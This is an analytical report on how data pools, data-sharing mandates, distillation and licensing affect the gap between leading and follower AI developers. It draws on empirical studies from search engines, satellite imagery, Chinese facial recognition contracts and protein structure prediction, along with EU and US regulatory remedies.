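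A rich developer can easily afford copyrighted works that would take up much of a frugal follower's budget. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, or about $3,000 per work. A settlement is not a licence price, but it gives a sense of scale. At that rate, the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent training its V3 model would cover fewer than 1,900 works.

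Cheap training therefore makes data more important to followers. Suppose the follower in the cost example cuts its computing bill from $900 million to $50 million. Its yearly cost per user falls from $220 to $50, and the $100 million it pays for data is now two thirds of its training budget. Free data from the pool would lower its cost per user to $30, against the leader's $29, removing nearly all of the difference instead of a tenth. Collective licensing might have a similar effect if it made prices affordable for small firms. Real Simple Licensing, a scheme that several large websites backed in September 2025, aims to replace one-to-one negotiations with standard terms, but it would not give followers access to text that a rival has licensed exclusively.

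Data made by experts is also for sale, but most followers cannot afford it. *Feeding the machine* attributes most recent improvements in AI to small datasets that specialists in fields such as programming and finance made to order. Küsters and Kullas expect reinforcement learning to move developers further from collecting web pages toward building precise tasks. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, reports that developers have outsourced much of the work of building reinforcement learning environments. Scale AI, once one of the largest data contractors, had over $1.4 billion in revenue from many competing developers in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company.

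The claim that followers lack money, not data, is true but misleading, because they would spend some of that money on data. A pool of expert-made tasks would work like a grant, which could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to any follower with the computing power to train on them. Good data is most valuable near the frontier. Developers are also publishing less about what they train on, which makes their choices harder to copy. Models with available, disclosed training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues.

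Internal company records matter less for general ability than for specialised products. Korinek and Vipra point out that a hospital group already has its own treatment data and can use it to fine-tune a model from any developer, so neither the leader nor a follower needs to own such records to sell a general model. A follower that wants to build its own medical or industrial model does need them, and they are more valuable to it because, as Abbott and Marar argue, having the right data matters more than having more data. A shortage of data can therefore be what holds specialists back.

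Users' conversations and corrections are the hardest kind of data to obtain, because developers collect them from their own customers and rarely sell them. Küsters and Kullas note that people cannot transfer their conversation history from one AI provider to another, and they suggest that authorities consider requiring large providers to allow it. Korinek and Vipra accept that such records help improve models but do not think they are the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from users can favour the firm that is behind if returns to extra data diminish quickly enough. Whether a lack of these records holds other developers back depends on how quickly returns diminish, which researchers have measured most directly in search engines.

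## What happened when followers got more data

A search engine can improve its rankings by recording which results people click when they type the same words. Google handles about 90% of web searches worldwide, so it has far more of these records than any rival. An American court and the EU have both required it to share some of them, and economists have tried to measure how much a rival would gain from the data.

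### Bing with Google's data

In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how much extra data improves search results. They also ran an experiment to find out how much users care about better results.

To measure the value of data, Allcott and colleagues sampled 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and followed every search for them over the next year. As searches built up, Bing sometimes moved a different result to the top, and users clicked on the new one more often. Clicks also change for reasons unrelated to quality. People who search for a news event on the day it happens usually want to read about it, while someone searching a month later may only want to check the date. The researchers therefore counted only the changes in clicks that came from a change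 in the top result.

Each doubling of the number of searches raised the click-through rate, the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result, by roughly the same amount. This pattern implies that having Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. Bing handles about 11% of the two engines' combined American desktop searches, so adding Google's data would give it about nine times as much as it has now. That is just over three doublings, each worth about 0.4 percentage points.

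The experiment involved 2,354 Americans who searched on desktop computers, 96% of them mainly with Google. Allcott and colleagues asked some of them to choose a search engine and helped them set it up. Only 1.2% of the Google users switched to Bing. They offered others $10 to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again without payment. A third of those who had switched stayed with Bing, and two thirds of them said it was better than they had expected.

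For some of the people who took the $10, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results, so that the least relevant came first. This reduced Bing's later market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the margin of error includes both no effect and a fall of 9 points. Trying Bing had a much clearer effect on users than the quality of its results did.

Allcott and colleagues then combined the two estimates to simulate several policies:

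| Policy | Google's market share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 88.9% | $0 |
| Google shares its search data | 88.9% | $0.01 |
| Users of Google's Chrome browser choose a search engine when they install it | 87.6% | $0.07 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then users choose | 74.2% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the default in every browser | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Sharing data has little effect partly because most Google users would never learn that Bing had improved. But it also had little effect in a simulation where everyone knew how good each engine was and thought about which one to use. Google's share fell to 75.7% without shared data and 75.6% with it.

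Allcott and colleagues call the data estimate more speculative than the rest of their work. They assume that extra data affects clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order. They also predict the effect on popular search terms from data on new ones, which seldom become popular. Still, the estimate is not unusually low. They find that going from 1 search for a term to 5,000 raises the click-through rate by 6.1 points, compared with the 3 to 5 points that Schaefer and Sapi found in 2023. Data sharing also mattered little even when they assumed that users react to quality as strongly as their experiment allows.

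A more serious limit is that the simulations leave out how much each company invests in its product. Prüfer and Schottmüller's case for sharing depends on investment, because they expect a follower with equal data to compete harder over many years. An estimate of how much Google's data would improve Bing's present system can't show what Microsoft would build if it could count on that data for a decade.

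Several of the economists have ties to Google or Microsoft. Allcott, Castillo and Musolff used to work at Microsoft Research. Gentzkow has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funded. Microsoft supplied the Bing records but had no right to review the paper, according to the economists' summary in ProMarket, an online publication about competition policy. Their conclusion favors Google, which has long argued that returns to search data diminish quickly, over Microsoft, which would receive the data.

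### Taking a leader's data away

Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, studied a large Chinese technology company that was new to search. Its app suggests ways to finish a query as the user types, ranking the company's own candidates together with candidates from a leading search engine's autocomplete service. In a 108-day experiment, the researchers randomly divided more than 2.3 million users into two groups, and the company stopped using the search engine's candidates for one group.

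Users without the leader's candidates clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often. Lei and colleagues found that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions causes a 1.85% fall in clicks on the top search result, so losing the leader's data reduced the company's clicks on that result by just under 1%.

The loss also shrank over time, from between 8.1% and 9% in the first three weeks to between 3.6% and 4.5% in the last three or four. Lei and colleagues think the company's own suggestions improved because it was collecting more of its own data. Their evidence is that the loss was smaller for queries that users had searched for more often. If they are right, relying on the leader had been holding back the company's own system. They suggest that a follower could keep the leader's candidates but rank them lower, which might preserve the short-term benefit without slowing its own learning as much.

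An earlier version of the paper, *The Value of External Data for Digital Platforms* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2023), adds that the loss affected both popular and niche topics but did not significantly change how much people used the suggestions. Similarly, in the Bing study, the leader's data improves a follower's product by about 5% but hardly changes how many people use it. Unlike the follower in the Bing study, the Chinese company received the leader's predictions but not the search records behind them, so its arrangement resembled distillation more than a data pool.

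### Satellite images and gold

Small firms gained much more when the US government released satellite images. NASA designed its Landsat mapping programme with farming in mind, but the images also helped gold prospectors, because a picture of a wide area can reveal geological features that people on the ground had missed.

Nagaraj (2022), in *The Private Impact of Public Data*, compared regions that Landsat mapped at different times, using delays caused by chance events such as cloud cover. Significant gold discoveries nearly doubled after Landsat mapped a region, and newcomers' share of them rose from about 10% to 25%.

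*The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), an early draft of the same work, reports that discoveries by "juniors", the industry's word for small prospecting companies, rose by a factor of 5.8, while discoveries by established "seniors" rose by a factor of 1.7. If seniors had made nine discoveries in an area and juniors one, then after Landsat seniors would make about 15 and juniors about 6. The ratio between them would fall from 9 to 2.6, but the absolute difference would grow from 8 discoveries to more than 9. Seniors also benefited from the programme, and they may have gained slightly more discoveries than juniors did.

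Juniors gained proportionally more because they started with less information. Senior firms could pay for their own aerial surveys, while juniors relied on public information or on what their founders had learned in earlier jobs. The images therefore duplicated part of what seniors already had. Similarly, in the earlier example, a pool narrows the gap more when the leader has already collected half of it.

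But in countries with unstable politics or uncertain regulation, Landsat helped only seniors find more gold. Prospecting also differs from AI because only one firm can discover a given deposit. A small company that finds one first doesn't have to share the discovery, whereas a follower that improves its AI model still has to compete with the leader's better one.

### Police video in China

Any prospector could use NASA's images, but Chinese police forces give their surveillance video only to the companies they hire. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied how this access affected firms that make facial recognition software. A firm that runs a face-matching system for a city's police can train its algorithms on large amounts of street video and then use those algorithms in products for shops.

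Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 facial recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They could not see how much data each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that the local government had bought. They then compared firms by whether their first police contract came from an area with many cameras or few.

Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than the others, equal to 20.2% of what they had released before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for governments. The two groups had released software at similar rates before their contracts, and Beraja and colleagues ruled out other explanations, such as better access to capital or political connections. But police contracts also helped firms that got little data, which released about 5.8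 more commercial products in the same three years. The extra data therefore probably accounts for only about a quarter of the growth among firms with data-rich contracts. The figures also don't measure the quality of the products.

The data went mainly to established firms. On average, firms with data-rich contracts were founded in 2007 or 2008 and had already released 27 software products, while those with data-poor contracts were founded in 2010 and had released 21. Companies that never won a government contract were younger still and released about 15 products in the whole period. Firms with data-rich contracts also seem to have had more capital, though a footnote in the article gives the opposite order. More companies bid for the data-rich contracts, and at lower prices, which suggests that they knew the data was valuable.

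Beraja and colleagues think government data contributed to the rise of China's facial recognition industry. If they are right, the contracts may have helped Chinese firms as a group compete with foreign ones while widening the gap between established and new firms at home.

### The Protein Data Bank

Biologists have spent decades building an open pool of data that is now used to train AI. The Protein Data Bank is the only worldwide archive of experimentally measured structures of proteins and similar molecules, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database*. It held over 180,000 structures when Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first published a database of predicted ones. Anyone can download the archive, but DeepMind was the first to make highly accurate predictions from it. In 2020 its AlphaFold2 model easily won a biennial contest in which teams predict protein structures from their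 chemical sequences.

Followers came close to AlphaFold2 in less than eight months. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) describes RoseTTAFold, a model from a team based mainly at the University of Washington. The team worked from what DeepMind had said at a conference, because DeepMind had not yet published its method. By July 2021 RoseTTAFold was more accurate than every system in the contest except AlphaFold2. The team thought part of the remaining gap might be due to limited hardware, which restricted the size of its models. DeepMind had reported using several chips for days on a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold's network took about ten minutes on one chip for a small protein.

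Reproducing AlphaFold2 itself required more than the archive. The model also learns from alignments, which line up related proteins to show which parts have evolved together. Calculating these takes a lot of computing power, and nobody had released a collection like DeepMind's. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2023) released more than 16 million of them in *OpenProteinSet*, together with structures that AlphaFold2 had predicted. They then used this data to train OpenFold, their own copy of AlphaFold2, on 44 Nvidia A100 chips. According to *OpenProteinSet*, a model of this kind can reach up to 90% of its final accuracy in less than 3% of the training time. Sharing processed data can also save followers the computing power they would need to repeat the calculations.

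AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in May 2024, can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. All its training data came from free public sources, according to *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. About six months later, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model that performed about as well. The team started from DeepMind's published method, used Protein Data Bank structures up to the same cut-off date, and needed only about a quarter of the computing time (Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues, 2024, *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*). *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* finds that AlphaFold 3 still has a slight advantage over three similar models. All four are less accurate on structures unlike those in their training data, so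 the limits of the public archive affect both the leader and its followers.

In February 2026 DeepMind's drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs (2026), announced the next advance, a system called IsoDDE. It doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on structures very different from the training data, according to company figures cited in The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. Isomorphic has not published the method, and Mohammed AlQuraishi, who works on OpenFold, complained in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* that "we know nothing of the details".

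Scientists disagree about whether private data explains the advance. Gabriele Corso, a developer of the Boltz models, doubts that it was essential, because his team is still making gains with public data. Diego del Alamo of the drug company Takeda pointed out that Isomorphic had sought access to drug companies' private structures, and that outsiders can't tell how much those structures contributed. Isomorphic's president, Max Jaderberg, credits a combination of computing power, data and algorithms.

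Private data clearly helps in at least one area, structural biology. The Protein Data Bank now holds more than 240,000 structures, but only about 10,600 contain a drug or drug candidate, according to *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network* by Apheris, a company that organises joint training for drug companies. Five drug companies, including Johnson & Johnson and AbbVie, trained a shared model on more than 20,000 of their own structures. Each company trained on its own computers and shared only the changes to the model, so no structures left its control.

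They started from OpenFold3, an open model that tries to reproduce AlphaFold 3. According to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, it is still an inexact copy because nobody outside DeepMind knows every detail of the original. The OpenFold Consortium released the model's training datasets and tools in March 2026, so other developers can start from the same point.

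The shared model beat the best public model that Apheris tested by 10 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and 11 on another. It also beat every model trained on only one company's data. These are the organiser's own figures, and the test structures came from the same five companies. The members own the model, so the pool improves the position of some of the world's largest drug companies but not that of universities or small biotechnology firms.

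### Distillation

Some followers use distillation to learn from leaders' models without permission. They send a stronger model many questions, collect the answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. Distillation narrows the gap more directly than a data pool does, because a pool can also improve the leader's model, while distillation usually helps only the follower.

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

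People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

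The disagreement is hard to settle because developers seldom disclose what they train on, and the US and Chinese governments both have an interest in the answer. The US has a stronger case for restricting access to American models if distillation explains most of China's progress, since restrictions would achieve less if that progress came from Chinese developers' own research.

The short lag of Chinese models behind American ones is also inconclusive, because either distillation or skilled engineers working from public information could produce it. The RoseTTAFold team came close to matching AlphaFold2 about as quickly after hearing a conference talk.

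Both accounts of Chinese progress could also be true. A developer without computing power and good engineers would gain little from distilling a leader's answers. If Chinese developers needed both the answers and the engineers, losing either would have slowed them a great deal, and there is no clear answer to which contributed more. It would be more useful to know how far they would fall behind without access to American models' outputs, but no published evidence measures this.

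Distillation alone probably can't put a follower ahead. A model trained to imitate another tends to reproduce that model's abilities, and leading developers have stronger models that they have not released. A follower that wants to overtake them has to add research or data of its own.

### What carries over to frontier training

The protein models are the closest of these cases to frontier AI, but their developers had enough computing power to train on the whole pool. OpenFold needed 44 chips, whereas frontier developers spend billions of dollars on computing power. So in protein research, data and method held followers back more than computing power did. The case is good evidence that an open pool lets followers catch up quickly when they can process all of it, but much weaker evidence about a language model developer whose computers could handle only a fraction of the data it received.

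Followers in protein research also learned the leader's method, first from a talk and later from detailed papers. Frontier language model developers now publish far less. A follower with access to a pool of training data would be in roughly the same position as academics looking at IsoDDE, who have the public archive but don't know what Isomorphic did with it. Distillation may partly make up for not knowing the method, because a leader's answers contain some of what its method achieved.

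The search studies bear most directly on chatbot conversations, though the diminishing returns that Allcott and colleagues measured may not fully apply to them. Clicks on one search term mostly improve the results for that term, but a correction to code a model wrote could help it with many other programming tasks. However, conversations are longer and more personal than search records, so a mandate would probably have to require developers to remove more from them before sharing them, which would make them less useful.

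Market shares would probably respond more in AI than in search, at least among some customers. Google users seldom try Bing, but software developers on OpenRouter can switch models easily, and their rapid move to open-weight models suggests that they do. People who use one chatbot out of habit may behave more like Google users. Shared data could therefore help a follower win business customers long before it wins many consumers.

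If American developers managed to stop distillation, the effects might resemble those in the experiment with search suggestions. The Chinese company's loss was largest in the first weeks and then halved as it collected its own data. Developers that rely on distillation could likewise fall behind at first and then build up data and skills they had not needed before. But training a frontier model is much harder than completing search queries, so they might take far longer to recover or never recover fully.

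Landsat data, which anyone could use, brought the largest proportional gains to newcomers, while police video went to firms already strong enough to win contracts. The US Genesis Mission, which chooses its partners, and China's data exchanges, which favour buyers with money, are more like the police contracts than Landsat. Such programmes are unlikely to bring a country's smaller developers closer to the frontier.

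## Who contributes, who is excluded and on what terms

The US government had no competitive reason to withhold its Landsat images from gold prospectors, but much of the data that AI followers lack belongs to companies that compete with them. So whether sharing helps followers depends on who agrees to contribute, whom the contributors let in and what each user pays.

### When an exchange holds together

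Close competitors gain the most from each other's data but also risk the most by sharing their own. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (November 2026) contrasts this with steelmaking, where two rivals need the same raw materials and so gain little by trading with each other.

In the same paper, an exchange counts as stable if no group of firms could all win more customers by leaving and sharing only with one another. The group must assume that all the other firms will respond by sharing everything among themselves, which is the worst case for the group.

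If every customer picks the most accurate product, a stable data exchange always exists, as long as more data never makes a product worse. Suppose three identical firms each have a product whose accuracy depends on how much data the firm receives from the others. If all three share everything, they tie and get a third of the customers each. Two of them do better by sharing only with each other, because they then get half each. The third firm can win customers only by matching the best firm, so an insider that took it as a new partner would still have half the market and no reason to switch.

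Many customers don't choose on accuracy alone, and some stay with a less accurate product because they know the brand or like the design. The excluded firm can then offer one insider all its data and ask for very little in return. The insider becomes the most accurate firm and takes more than half the market, while the excluded firm wins at least a few customers. The original exchange breaks up, and there may be no stable arrangement to replace it.

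Larger exchanges can break up too. If ten identical firms share everything and market share is proportional to accuracy, each has 10% of customers. If seven of them leave and share only among themselves, each receives data from six others, while the remaining three each receive data from only two. The seven then have 12.5% of customers each and the three about 4%. With a very large number of firms, no group can leave and raise every member's share by more than about 21%. A government might therefore hold a pool together by raising the value of membership by somewhat more than that, for example by adding public data or computing time.

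Equal profit-sharing would also restore stability. If firms that break away must split their combined revenue equally, a successful firm has no reason to team up with a weak one, and a stable exchange always exists. But competition authorities would probably object to rivals pooling their revenue.

The paper tests a simple procedure for finding a stable exchange when customers always choose the best product. It starts with every firm in the exchange and removes the least accurate one, as long as the remaining firms can still beat any group of outsiders. The test used 20,640 observations of Californian housing, divided among 12 imaginary firms that each needed the others' data to predict house prices. The procedure found a stable exchange in all 30 trials, and in 89% of 200 further trials with random numbers. Because it removes the least accurate firms first, the simulations suggest that a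 voluntary exchange would drop those firms, though they can't show that real companies would behave this way.

### A contract that every firm would sign

Firms can share some of their data rather than all or none of it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, also from November 2026, sets out a contract that raises every firm's profit by the same percentage. The firms in its model hold different numbers of similar records and use equally good software. Accurate predictions affect a firm's profit in two ways, by making customers more likely to visit and more likely to buy once there.

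Under the contract, the firm with the most data receives everyone else's. This raises its accuracy by some factor, and each of the other firms gets just enough data to raise its own accuracy by the same factor:

P(Nᵢ) = P(nᵢ) × P(n_total) / P(n_largest)

P(n) is the accuracy a firm reaches with n records. Firm i starts with nᵢ records and ends up with Nᵢ. The total number of records is n_total, and the largest firm starts with n_largest. Because every firm improves by the same factor, none gains customers from another.

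The table applies the model to the leader with 8 units of data and the follower with 1, using the accuracy formula n/(n + 1). It compares the contract, full sharing, and a reciprocal rule under which each firm receives exactly as much data as it gives. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* attributes the reciprocal rule to Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis.

| Arrangement | Leader's data | Follower's data | Leader's accuracy | Follower's accuracy | Change in leader's profit | Change in follower's profit |
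|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 8 | 1 | 88.9% | 50% | – | – |
| Equal-gain contract | 9 | 1.03 | 90% | 50.6% | +1.25% | +1.25% |
| Equal amounts exchanged | 9 | 2 | 90% | 66.7% | −9% | +58% |
| Everything shared | 9 | 9 | 90% | 90% | −21% | +150% |

The leader would sign only the equal-gain contract. Under it, the follower hands over its whole dataset and gets almost nothing back, about 0.03 units. The gap also widens slightly on both measures. The absolute gap grows from 38.9 to 39.4 points, and the ratio of the follower's failure rate to the leader's rises from 4.5 to 4.9.

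The contract does solve one practical problem, which is that a firm might hide some of its records so that its rivals learn less, while still using them itself. A firm that declares less also receives less, and the paper proves that a firm never gains by hiding data if returns to data diminish.

The researchers tested the contract on hotel bookings from the travel site Expedia. They trained models to predict which of 100 types of hotel a customer would book, and divided 20,000 records among two to ten imaginary firms. The contract raised profits by between 8% and 68%. The increase was smallest with two very unequal firms and an easy prediction task, and largest with several firms of similar size and a hard task. Returns to data did not diminish perfectly smoothly in these records, so firms sometimes gained by hiding data, but by at most 0.04% when one firm cheated and 1.4% when two did.

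These results suggest that frontier developers have more reason to share data with one another than with followers. But firms in the model differ only in how many records they hold, so it leaves out the advantage a follower could gain from having unique records. For example, a hospital group with records that no AI developer has could bargain for much more than its size would suggest.

A small firm may also choose to give its data to a larger one. Bhargava and colleagues, whose model showed why a specialist might do so for free, give the example of the smartwatch maker Mobvoi. Buyers of one Mobvoi watch must let Google collect their data, although Google sells a competing watch, and in return Mobvoi can use Google's servers. They advise regulators to be especially careful about encouraging this kind of sharing, since it can leave customers worse off. They also conclude that no single mandate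 would suit every market.

### How a mandate can cost customers

A sharing mandate takes the decision to share data away from the leader, but it can make followers compete less. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled two firms that improve their products by learning from customers. A follower may sell below cost for a while, because each new customer brings data that will improve its product. If it expects a mandate to give it the leader's data anyway, it has less reason to cut its price. The leader then faces weaker competition and can charge more.

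Suppose that what the leader has learned adds $10 a year to the value of its product for each customer, but that without this learning the follower's product would be worth $5 a year more than the leader's. Suppose also that the follower could learn everything the leader knows by serving the market for one year.

Without a mandate, the follower sells at $5 below cost in the first year and wins every customer. It recovers the loss later, once its product is better. If a mandate will give the follower the leader's data at the end of the first year, the follower no longer needs to sell below cost, so the leader keeps the market for that year and charges $5 above cost. Each customer is $5 worse off, and the follower wins the market a year later. Both firms are better off, because the leader earns $5 per customer and the follower avoids losing $5 per customer.

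The result reverses if the follower's product is no better than the leader's apart from the data. Without a mandate, the follower then has no profitable way to win the market, so the leader charges $10 above cost every year. Sharing the data makes the two products equal, and competition brings the price down to cost. A mandate therefore hurts customers only when the follower would have competed hard for the market without it. Even then, according to Hagiu and Wright, the firms and customers together do at least as well with the mandate as without it.

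Hagiu and Wright (2021) call the overall effect on customers ambiguous in *Data-enabled learning*, a plain-language article on the same research. The harm in their model comes through prices, so it may be smaller for search engines, which are free to use. AI followers do compete on price, so a mandate to share chatbot conversations poses a more serious risk. A single unexpected transfer would avoid the problem, but a duty lasting years gives followers time to rely on it.

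### The European rules

The EU has two laws that force companies to share data, and they treat the largest companies differently. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars, tractors and household appliances. A tractor's owner can tell the manufacturer to send the data to another company, but not to a gatekeeper, one of the very large platform companies that the EU has designated under the Digital Markets Act. Recipients also may not pass the data on to a gatekeeper.

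The Data Act's exclusion of gatekeepers covers some frontier AI developers but not others. When the Act began to apply, the gatekeepers included Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A farmer could therefore send tractor data to OpenAI but not to Google. The EU chose the gatekeepers for their control of platforms such as app stores and social networks, rather than for their AI development.

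The Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer competing search engines its data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click, on fair and non-discriminatory terms. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, but it was of little use. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the dataset included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. The data was also about four and a half months old on average when a buyer received it.

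The filter removed the searches that rivals most needed. Any search engine can answer a search for "Facebook", but unusual searches are harder. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a figure from the US case against Google that DuckDuckGo, a small search engine, has relied on. Of 3.7 million different phrases searched for on Google or Bing in one week, 93% appeared only on Google. According to PPC Land, Google's offer left out 90% to 100% of unique searches and barred AI chatbots, and the European Commission saw no meaningful uptake.

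In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do, and on 16 July it adopted a binding decision. AI chatbots that can search the web are now eligible to receive data, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page. Google must start sharing data in January 2027, so nobody has yet received any under the new terms.

The terms are much better for recipients than Google's own offer:

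- **Detail:** recipients get daily records with more precise locations, instead of quarterly summaries by country.
- **Duration:** a company can have access for five years, up from three.
- **Price:** Google may charge according to what sharing costs it, and cannot set the price by what the data is worth.
- **Security:** recipients must sign contracts and pass audits, and Google may assess whether sharing with a particular company poses a serious security risk.

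The rules on recipients are strict, but DuckDuckGo complains that nobody outside Google will audit the costs and filters Google reports, which determine how much rivals pay and what data they get. DuckDuckGo has an interest because it hopes to buy the data, but its point applies to any mandate that lets the data holder calculate its own price. Google argues that the bigger danger is to the privacy of millions of Europeans.

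Large AI developers appear to count as recipients. OpenAI should qualify because ChatGPT can search the web. Although Microsoft is a gatekeeper, Rijo expects Bing to be able to use the data at once, as will DuckDuckGo. He expects the smaller European search engines Ecosia and Qwant to have to build the necessary systems first. The duty may therefore help Google's strongest rivals most, but it can't give Google a data advantage, because Google already has all the data.

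Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, warned that the Commission's method might not be enough to anonymise data in other circumstances. A mandate to share chatbot conversations would probably need its own method. Talus also noted that Google and each recipient will have separate responsibilities under EU privacy law for any personal data that remains, which adds to a small company's costs.

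### The American remedy

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data with "qualified competitors", after ruling that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He had found that Google collects in 13 months as much data as Bing would gather in 17.5 years.

To qualify under the judgment, a company must meet security standards, show that it plans to compete with Google in search or search advertising, and pose no risk to US national security. The definition has no upper limit on size and covers companies that do not yet run a search engine, so OpenAI would probably qualify if it presented such a plan. A Chinese developer would probably fail the national security test.

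The remedy could still change or disappear. Both sides have appealed, and in October 2026 they asked the federal appeals court in Washington to hear the case as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. If the court overturned the verdict against Google, the duty to share would lose its legal basis. The two sides also disagree about what the existing order requires. Google says the government's proposals go beyond it, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

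Some critics consider the remedy too weak. *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the judge let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, and that the government wants the appeals court to forbid this. Vaheesan argues in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026) that the courts left Google with its "competitive weapons". He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government. Allcott and colleagues' estimate that Google's data would barely change Bing's market share supports the view that sharing data is not enough by itself.

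### Paying the people who supply the data

Laws on search data set the terms between companies, but the data comes from people who searched, clicked or wrote something. Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, examined 73 public deals for AI training data. Only six mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the material, and only one of those gave a sum, $2,500. The deals with published values totalled $677.3 million. Reddit had signed licences worth $203 million by early 2024, and the volunteers who wrote its posts received nothing.

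OpenAI was the largest buyer, with 24 of the 73 deals. Jia and colleagues argue that people will eventually supply less good data if they get nothing for it, leaving researchers and start-ups, as well as large developers, with worse material. They want a market that records where each piece of data came from, tests how useful it is for a given task and pays contributors accordingly. But records of origin are poor. They cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% lacked licence information.

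Individual writers have little bargaining power, because anyone who has a copy of their work can make another for almost nothing. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers, artists and other producers form groups that negotiate with AI developers through organisations they trust. The groups would bargain over payment, permitted uses and what developers must report. Governments would have to confirm that producers can set terms together without breaking competition law.

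Vincent and colleagues expect collective bargaining to reduce the concentration of power in AI. Bargaining would take some of the income from data away from the largest companies, but it could also widen the gap between developers, because a frontier developer can pay a higher price for text much more easily than a start-up can. The bargaining groups could avoid this by charging small developers less, and they might choose to if they wanted more than a few possible buyers.

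### Four ways to run a pool

The same data can have very different effects under different access rules. The table starts again from a leader with 8 units and a follower with 1, and adds a pool of 10 units that neither firm had before. A contributor-only pool contains no outside data, so in that row the two firms exchange equal amounts of their own. Under paid access, the follower can afford 2 units at full price or all 10 at a fifth of that price.

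| Design | Leader's data | Follower's data | Leader ÷ follower | Main difficulty of enforcement | Risk of resale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to all | 18 | 11 | 1.6 | None | None, since anyone can have the data |
| Followers only | 8 | 11 | 0.7 | Deciding who is a follower | High |
| Contributors only | 9 | 2 | 4.5 | Checking what members contribute | Moderate |
| Paid, one price for all | 18 | 3 | 6 | Collecting payment | Moderate |
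| Paid, with a discount for small users | 18 | 11 | 1.6 | Checking who is small | High |

A data pool open to all is easy to run because nobody has to check applicants or watch for leaks. But leading developers benefit too, and a follower without the computing power to use the data may fall further behind. An open pool therefore suits data that the leaders already have, since that data can help only the others.

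Giving only followers access to the data narrows the gap most, since the leader gets nothing new. This requires a legal definition of a follower, and a definition written for another purpose can easily miss a frontier developer, as the EU's gatekeeper list shows. A threshold based on revenue, computing power or test scores would fit better, but a company just under the threshold might hold back to stay below it.

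Keeping the data away from leaders is harder still. Because copying costs almost nothing, a single member could sell the whole pool to a leader, which would pay well for data it couldn't get otherwise. A leader could also buy a member company, or hire most of its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection AI. Even a member that kept the data secret might release a model trained on it, and a leader could train its own model on that model's answers. A secure computing environment like the one the EU plans for health records would prevent direct copying, but few have enough computing power to train a large model.

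**Contributors only.** Requiring members to contribute gives data holders a reason to share, because they get something in return. But it favours developers that already have data, and in the table the leader would lose profit by joining on equal terms. A pool that let the leader set the terms would probably end up close to the equal-gain contract. Members could also fill their quota with poor records or AI-generated text, so someone would have to test quality. Resale is less tempting than in a followers-only pool, because members that sold the pool's data would also be selling their own. The five drug companies that trained a shared model further reduced the risk of resale by keeping their structures on their own computers.

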